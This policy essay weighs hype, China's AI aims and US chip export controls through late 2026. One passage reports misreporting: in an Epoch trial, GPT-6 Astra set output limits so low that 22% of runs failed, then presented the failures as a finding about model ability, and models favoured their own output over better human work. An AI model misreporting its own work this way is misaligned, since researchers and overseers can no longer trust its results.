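Critics of the argument for racing make two claims that people in Washington often merge. The first is that AI technology is overhyped. The second is that China is not trying to build AGI first, so the United States is racing alone. Either claim could be true without the other. AI could become as powerful as Aschenbrenner expected while China's leaders paid AGI little attention, and China could be racing hard toward a technology that never works.

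The hype claim covers several separate beliefs, which have different consequences for policy.

| Hype claim | What it recommends, if true | What it does to the case for racing China |
|---|---|---|
| Models are too unreliable | Keep people checking their work | Weakens it where mistakes are costly, as in choosing military targets |
| Returns will not repay the spending | Protect banks, pensions and electricity customers from a crash | Very little, since governments often pay for strategic goods that lose money |
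| AGI is a poor concept for policy | Write rules and forecasts about specific abilities | Removes the finish line from the race to AGI |
| Adoption is slow even when ability is high | Help hospitals, factories and agencies use what exists | Moves the contest from invention to diffusion |

### The "normal technology" thesis

The best-known statement of the claim that people will adopt AI slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, which can have major effects but which people adopt over decades and stay in charge of. They object to treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being.

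Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating four steps that forecasters tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organizations rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own pace, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar gap between steps in early figures on generative AI. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using it, but that use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

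Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, and for good reason. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. Hospitals that hear of this will want long trials of the next product, however capable it is.

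Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, which matters a great deal in Washington. Armed forces can also be slow to buy new technology, but a general who fears losing a war may accept risks that a hospital would not.

Some readers took the essay "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that AI would soon stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that people who moved toward the essay's view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. The thesis concerns what happens after a model exists, so a weak model does little to confirm it and a strong model does little to refute it. This makes the thesis hard to test over a year or two.

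The current version is harder to misread that way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between ability and effect. Many AI executives score high on potential and low on bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think the same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the technology down. People who want to preserve existing professions and rules score low on potential and high on bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both and complain that few people join them.

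Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A skeptic replies that clinical trials take years, so finding drugs faster changes little. They accept the skeptic's point but also want to ask whether trials could safely be made faster. An official who cites them as proof that AI is hype has misread them, because they expect large effects and disagree with the executives mostly about what determines how quickly those effects arrive.

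*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, disputes the essay's central inference that AI resembles past technologies because its impacts will arrive gradually. The reply grants that the impacts may be gradual at first, but argues that an unprecedented technology could also begin slowly. It still accepts that the essay's policies may be right, though for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, the West must not slow its defenses and must keep control of the technology's direction. People with opposite views of AI can therefore support similar policies, even if one of them wants a race.

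### How reliable models are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

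The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's method to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals. An error of that size would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours, and even 12 hours would be a large advance on one hour.

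Mathematics provides even stronger evidence. An OpenAI model proved the Yang-Mills existence and mass gap conjecture, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The conjecture concerns whether the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis, and whether the lightest particle they describe must have some mass. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages. Linford (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof refutes the older skeptical belief that language models only rearrange what they have read and cannot reason their way to anything new.

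But models are much weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded the output on the criteria they would use for an employee's work. The two leading models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of runs could not return an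 answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

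These results come from one small organization, Epoch, and its graders were judging models that might replace them. The results also changed quickly. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, if the two sets of grades are comparable. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. A skeptic who cites Epoch's results in a policy argument will probably need to recheck them within months.

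OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show the same unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. The commentator Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he extrapolated METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. So if an employer needs a job done four times in five rather than about half the time, the length of job an agent can handle falls from hours to minutes.

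Naam's comparison has weaknesses, several of which he discusses. The index behind his extrapolation may be a poor guide, Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some requests in a company's logs may be impossible for anyone. He also compares a forecast based on tidy test problems with a record of messy work. These weaknesses don't justify dismissing the gap between the forecast and the record, which is too large, but part of it may come from the tasks rather than the agents.

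Training explains much of the pattern. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. This works well for code and proofs, which a computer can check, but poorly for choosing a research direction, because the result may take years to judge. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measured speedup was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference between these two kinds of work a "growing chasm".

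The claim that models are unreliable therefore holds only in a narrower form than the usual one. Models can do extraordinary things in fields where their answers can be checked, but people still have to supervise them closely in work that calls for judgment. This is only partly reassuring for national security, because finding a flaw in an enemy's software is a checkable task, although deciding whether to exploit the flaw takes judgment.

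### Whether the spending will pay

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, calculated in 2024 that the industry's customers would have to spend $600 billion a year on AI to justify the investment in it, far more than they were spending. Nvidia was on course to sell about $150 billion of chips a year. Cahn doubled that figure to include buildings, power and other data center costs, then doubled it again because the companies that rent the computing power need a profit margin too.

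Whether AI is overstated is still an open question in late 2026. Anthropic's stock market debut in November was a blockbuster, as Newsroom America noted, but a high share price reflects investors' hopes. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, or more than $5 million over a working year. An AI company might gladly pay that for a better frontier model, but a law firm or an insurer probably would not, so spending inside AI companies is weak evidence of what the wider economy will pay.

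AI could still be a powerful technology even if the skeptics about returns are right. Many investors in Britain's railways lost their money in the 1840s, but the country kept the railways. A crash could hurt the American position by cutting off the private money that pays for most of the country's AI research, while Chinese companies carried on with state support. A senator who expects a bubble could therefore reasonably worry more about China.

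### AGI as a target for policy

Forecasts of AGI are hard to use partly because definitions of it differ, as the two compared earlier do. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* raises a more basic objection, that researchers dispute both ideas behind the term, intelligence and generality. The paper warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they share a goal.

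The results of 2026 strengthen this objection. A model that can settle a famous conjecture but can't reliably design a simple chart exceeds AGI by one measure and falls short of it by another. If Congress tied money or emergency powers to the arrival of AGI, lawyers and scientists could argue for years about whether it had arrived.

Some forecasters have responded by choosing narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now forecasts the "superhuman AI researcher". It defines this roughly as the point at which a company forced to choose between its AI researchers and a team of the world's best human researchers would keep the AI. An outsider could in principle observe whether a company had reached that point. The case against AGI as a concept therefore holds up, but the term's vagueness does not show that the danger is distant.

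### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

The claim that adoption will be slow has held up better in 2026 than the claim about ability, since nobody has shown hospitals or ministries reorganizing in months. It is weakest for AI laboratories, which can use a new model without a clinical trial, employ people who already know the tools, and have the next model as their product. If AI can speed up AI research, its abilities could grow very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy adjusted at its normal pace.

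METR's researchers estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters in their group now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of its arrival before 2029.

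That is a large change of mind to base on one estimate, and the public cannot see most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it.

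Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing the same possibility from the outside, by asking agents to do open-ended AI research from start to finish. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because agents that write code and run experiments for human researchers can double a laboratory's speed without being able to choose what to study. The disagreement is about whether the work left to humans will limit the pace, which was also Aschenbrenner's worry about automating only 70% of the job. If models learn to judge research as well as they now write code, slow adoption elsewhere will matter less to the balance of power than the 2025 essay implied.

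### What Beijing's plans ask for

The second claim, that China is not racing to AGI, rests partly on the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for using AI but none for building AGI. The plan directs ministries and provinces to put AI into scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and to cooperate on it abroad. It aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted the new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, it aims for China to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent" economy and society.

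The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, supports the same conclusion. The Communist Party's recommendations for it, adopted in October 2025, call for using AI across the whole economy (the "AI+" policy) and for China to take the lead in AI's industrial applications. They reserve "extraordinary measures" for technologies in which China depends on foreigners. That list includes chips, machine tools and basic software, but not AI models. This is consistent with a government that fears losing its supply of components more than losing a race to superintelligence, although a government pursuing superintelligence would also need chips.

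Investment figures also suggest that China is not making an all-out effort. Private American investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Four American companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone.

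It is easy to read too much into these figures. The Stanford comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state provides through investment funds, cheap loans and subsidized electricity. Low spending can also mean companies can't buy what they want. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. American export controls may therefore have caused some of the restraint that critics of the race cite as proof of China's intentions.

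### Three readings of China's aims

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks China is trying to build an entire AI industry. *Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND study he coauthored, describes state support at every level, from chips and data centers to laboratories, training and applications. The purpose is largely economic. China wants to raise productivity and depend less on American suppliers. Chan thinks industrial policy will probably help China close the gap, even if officials waste money on the way.

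Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studies how Chinese AI policy changes. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), he and Scott Singer described how it swings between promoting the technology and controlling it. Leaders loosen controls when the economy is weak or when they think China is behind, and tighten them when they feel confident. This account gives little support to the idea that China has a fixed plan for world domination through AGI. It also makes current policy poor evidence of what policy will be in 2028, particularly if American laboratories announce something that frightens Chinese leaders.

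Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the most direct attack on the race framing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He considers the race narrative dangerous because companies and officials use it to argue against regulation, it makes cooperation on safety look naive, and it may persuade China to start racing, which Rendall and colleagues also fear. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that the language of a race could do harm even if no race existed.

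Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is strongest against the claim that China is already racing. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who predicted only that Beijing would join the race later. A supporter of racing can accept everything the AI+ plan says and still want a head start. The two men disagree about whether an American lead would deter China or provoke it.

### Founders, secrecy and the fast follower

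Some influential people in China do aim to build AGI. Liang has said it is DeepSeek's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and was only a step toward superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged the government in 2023 to give AGI the priority that Mao's China gave to nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told officials that year to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.

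Liang's ambition does not mean China has a national AGI program, and his company began without one. But a few American laboratories also pursued AGI for years before officials took the idea seriously. If Chinese founders persuade their government as American founders persuaded theirs, China's policy could change quickly, and analysts who read only state plans would notice late.

Beijing may also hide what it is doing. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had secretly built a prototype of the machine used to make the most advanced chips, in a project that people involved compared to the Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The report is good evidence that China could have an AGI program without making it public. But it offers little evidence that such a program exists, because the secret project was aimed at China's dependence on foreign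 equipment, which the Party's published recommendations also complain about.

China would find it hard to hide a race to AGI. The effort would need huge numbers of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, whose colleagues would notice their absence from companies and conferences. Chinese laboratories also continue to publish open-weight models, which would be odd if China expected the winner to take everything. Analysts could watch for early warnings, such as the state taking over companies' computing power or stopping those releases.

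The strongest argument against complacency is that China can compete even if it is not trying to be first. A fast follower can copy published methods, train on the outputs of American models, steal what it can't copy, and then apply the results widely. If the normal technology thesis is right, most of the wealth and military usefulness will come from wide application, which is the purpose of the AI+ plan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them, so the plan may fall short of its targets. Even so, an official who dismisses China because it isn't chasing AGI overlooks the competition to apply AI widely.

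The same reply is a problem for people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage. If a country a few months behind can catch up and remain dangerous, being first is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed. China's ability to follow quickly is a good reason to protect laboratories, secure computer networks and speed up adoption at home, which would all be worth doing even if nobody ever builds AGI.

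## Racing for market share instead of superintelligence: the dispute over chips

People who doubt that AGI is near but still want to beat China see the race as one for market share. As Trump's AI czar, David Sacks said, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning," a remark quoted in Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The "stack" is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centers to models and applications.

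The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI bears on the chip dispute because the danger of selling chips to China depends on when AGI arrives. Chips sold to a Chinese laboratory in 2025 could help it build AGI first if the decisive moment comes in 2027. But if the contest is still going in 2035, those chips will be obsolete, and China's ability to make its own will matter much more. Someone with long timelines can therefore see an American ban as subsidizing a competitor, since it sends Chinese customers to Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, and their money helps Huawei improve.

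### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, wrote it with Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Its first line places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Transformer notes.

Much of the plan concerns domestic policy, including fewer regulations and faster permits for data centers. According to CSET's summary, the part on diplomacy and security describes an "American AI Exports Program" to sell allies complete packages of American technology. The plan also backs open models "founded on American values". These can also win market share, because developers abroad often build on models they can download for free.

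The same part of the plan proposes tightening controls by exploring features that would reveal a chip's location, closing gaps in the limits on chipmaking equipment, and pressing allies to adopt matching rules. Selling to friends while withholding technology from rivals is a coherent policy, but it is hard to apply to China, which is both the main rival and a market worth tens of billions of dollars to American chipmakers.

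In May 2025, Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" in defense of exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (Kahl and Mitre, *The Real AI Race*, *Foreign Affairs*). He later made a similar case for selling to China. As *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) summarizes it, he argued that strict controls had cost American companies revenue and helped the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon gain customers, and that Washington would keep some leverage over Chinese AI if it ran on American chips.

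The point about revenue is easier to defend than the point about leverage. Washington has leverage only if it might cut off supply, and a buyer who expects that has a strong reason to develop a substitute. Chinese officials already knew that supply could be cut off, because the United States had been restricting chip exports to China since October 2022.

### Five races, and adoption at home

Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, and Mitre, of RAND, think AGI and market share are both too narrow to define the race. They count five races and believe the United States leads narrowly in the first and has a much less secure position in the others.

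| Race | Weakness they see | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate, including the race to AGI | Chinese models are only months behind, and China steals American research | Strict export controls and better security at laboratories |
| To use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Agencies buy slowly and get no early access to new models | Joint development with AI companies |
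| To use AI throughout the economy | China installs more industrial robots, and job losses could cause unrest in the United States | Tax credits for AI in industry, and retraining for workers |
| To supply the world's AI technology | American investors favor rich countries, while China offers others cheap systems that are good enough | Government-backed finance and access to American cloud computing |
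| To the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid | Each side is tempted to cut corners | Crisis exercises and narrow cooperation with China |

Sacks's 80 percent measures only the fourth race. Kahl and Mitre want to win that one too, but they also credit chip controls with helping to preserve the American lead in the first race. So an official can campaign for American technology in Africa and Latin America without wanting to sell advanced chips to China.

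Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a historical reason to care about the third race. Ding argues that countries pull ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. It also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan excelled at making electronics, while American businesses made broader use of computers.

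Ding's argument supports people who think Washington is too concerned with who builds AGI first. It supports Sacks's position much less, because Ding writes about adoption inside a country, while Sacks counts customers abroad. A chip sold in Jakarta earns Nvidia money but doesn't make a factory in Ohio more productive. Selling chips to China could even help it with adoption, where Ding thinks it is weak, because hospitals and factories need computing power to run AI models.

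### From the H20 to the H200

Trump's second administration inherited an argument over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the American export limits. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses.

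John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, questioned whether the deal was legal. Moolenaar also objected to giving the government a financial reason to approve sales that would improve China's AI. That incentive is a serious problem because the licensing office is supposed to judge security risks, and the Treasury now gains whenever the office approves a sale.

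Trump went further in December 2025, when he said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and would take 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Within eight months the administration had gone from banning the H20 to allowing a far more powerful chip. It still withheld Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced line.

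The detailed terms followed in January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for such chips, and it now promised to consider applications case by case. The change covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

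- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- American customers must not face delays because of the exports.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm how powerful the chips are.

The bureau justified the looser policy by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It had also cited national security when it imposed the controls in 2022, so a reader can infer little from that justification about which theory of the race an official holds.

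Khawam calculated that the 50% cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of H200 quality, about twice what its own factories were likely to produce in 2026, roughly tripling its supply. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS doubted that anyone could verify the exporters' promises, since a buyer can move chips once they are inside China and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, concluded that no permissive policy could be both enforceable and safe, and wanted a complete ban.

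Beijing complicated the dispute by discouraging purchases of American chips. It told Chinese companies not to order the H20, then instructed them to pause their H200 orders. It later gave some large companies conditional approval, but reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips as well. McGuire considers this reluctance "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese developers badly need computing power. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

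Beijing's conduct counts against Sacks's theory. He expected sales to reduce China's demand for its own chips, but Beijing is protecting its chipmakers from that effect by ordering companies to buy both imported and domestic chips. "The purpose of importing is to catch up better," said Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association.

### What Nvidia, Anthropic and Congress wanted

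Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case more carefully in his December 2026 written testimony to senators, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He said that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The second principle limits the first, because an exporter following both would have to hold back its best products for a time.

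Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison makes sense if, as he assumes, a few years of computing power could decide who controls the most important technology in history. It makes much less sense to someone who sees Nvidia's H200 chip as a component for chatbots and factory software. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their positions, because Nvidia profits from Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that want the chips.

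Congress has mostly sided with the critics of chip sales. In the fall of 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. His aim, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), was to give Congress the same oversight of advanced chips as it has of arms sales. The committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. That version would do the following:

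- For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before it approved a license for China or another adversary. Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale.
- For more powerful chips, including top-end Blackwell models, the department would have to refuse a license.
- The department would also have to refuse licenses for many new chips at or above roughly the H200's level, to stop companies from designing around the limits as Nvidia had done with the H20.
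- All existing licenses for covered chips would end, and new ones would have to wait until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead.
- Trusted American cloud companies could send chips to friendly countries with less paperwork.

The outright bans would matter most, because a president could veto a resolution against a particular sale. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales without blocking a sale. Notification would still make sales public and give opponents time to organize.

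The bill divided Republicans. Many of Trump's supporters thought it undermined his authority, as Axios reported in *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). When a social media post called the bill an attack on presidential power, Sacks replied, "Correct." Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present", warned that "Congress is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, supported the bill but wanted it to ban the H200 outright.

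Mast's argument does not depend on AGI. In June he and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, described an "indefinite race" with China, in remarks that Banks's office published as *JUST IN* (2026). Although an indefinite race would seem to favor the patient commercial strategy, Mast wants to withhold the chips now because he assumes that any computing power China buys for civilian use is also available to its military. The dispute over exports is therefore not simply between people who believe in AGI and people who doubt it.

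### Rented chips and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can rent one in a data center in, say, Malaysia and use it over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

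Those data centers would be an American success by Sacks's score, because they ran on American chips, but a failure to anyone trying to keep China from building advanced AI. There is no obvious way to tell the two apart by market share without also considering who is using the technology and for what.

Chinese companies may also have obtained advanced chips through their foreign subsidiaries. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for these chips, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It was then unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still needed a license. Quartz (2026) reported that some subsidiaries might have obtained Blackwell chips without one. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a 2023 license requirement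 still applied to these companies wherever they operated (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The bureau did not close the rental route until November. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had pushed for action for months and that Commerce had stood in the way. McGuire called the arrangement unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

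A scandal had added to the pressure. Huang resigned in November after news of his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Nvidia's Huang says he never gave her sensitive information. The company's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. Nvidia then promised to require firms that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities, and said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers, according to Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*.

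Huang has also changed his account of smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and joked about the weight of the machines (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the affair was not the main question and asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

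It is uncertain how many restricted Nvidia chips reached China, but SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that those that did draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the November rule. Both figures come from one firm, but they suggest that the old controls let many chips through and that the new ones are expensive.

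### The rules in force in December 2026

The January rule covers direct sales to China. The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, covers rented computing power and adds five countries where the bureau sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details, some of which could change after a public comment period that ends in January 2027.

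| What a company wants to do | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Export an H200, an MI325X or a qualifying weaker chip from the United States to China | It needs a license, and the bureau decides case by case |
| Sell Blackwell or other more powerful AI chips to China | It needs a license, and the bureau presumes it will refuse |
| Sell restricted AI chips to a Chinese company's branch in another country | It needs a license, and the bureau presumes it will refuse |
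| Supply a data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | It needs a license; data centers already doing this have until February 17, 2027, to get one |
| Sell advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | It needs a license, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company |

The bureau set the limit on renting fairly low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000, and about 570 chips just under that rating would reach the limit. A large AI data center can hold tens of thousands. The exemption for American buyers also protects market share, because American cloud companies can keep expanding in Southeast Asia while Megaspeed and similar firms need permission.

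Congress may soon tighten the rules again. On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of a defense bill that would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and require businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, cite McGuire, who reads the bill as banning Blackwell sales to China for 18 months. The bill also contains a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House had not yet voted on the bill. Shepardson and Freifeld trace the momentum behind these measures to the revelations about Huang and Megaspeed, so the shift in Congress is weak evidence that members have changed their minds about AGI.

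### When controls are worth their cost

A short calculation shows how much of the dispute depends on timing. Let *p* be the chance that decisive AI, meaning AI powerful enough to settle the contest, arrives before China can make enough advanced chips itself. Let *B* be the benefit of controls if that happens. Let *C* be their cost if it doesn't, including lost sales and a stronger Huawei. Controls pay when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

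*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 10 and *C* is 4. The threshold is then 4/14, or about 0.29. An official who puts *p* at 0.4 expects a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2.4, and should support controls. If a disappointing year for AI lowers that estimate to 0.2, the expected benefit falls to 2 and the expected cost rises to 3.2, so the same official should now favor selling, even if nothing about China or its intentions has changed.

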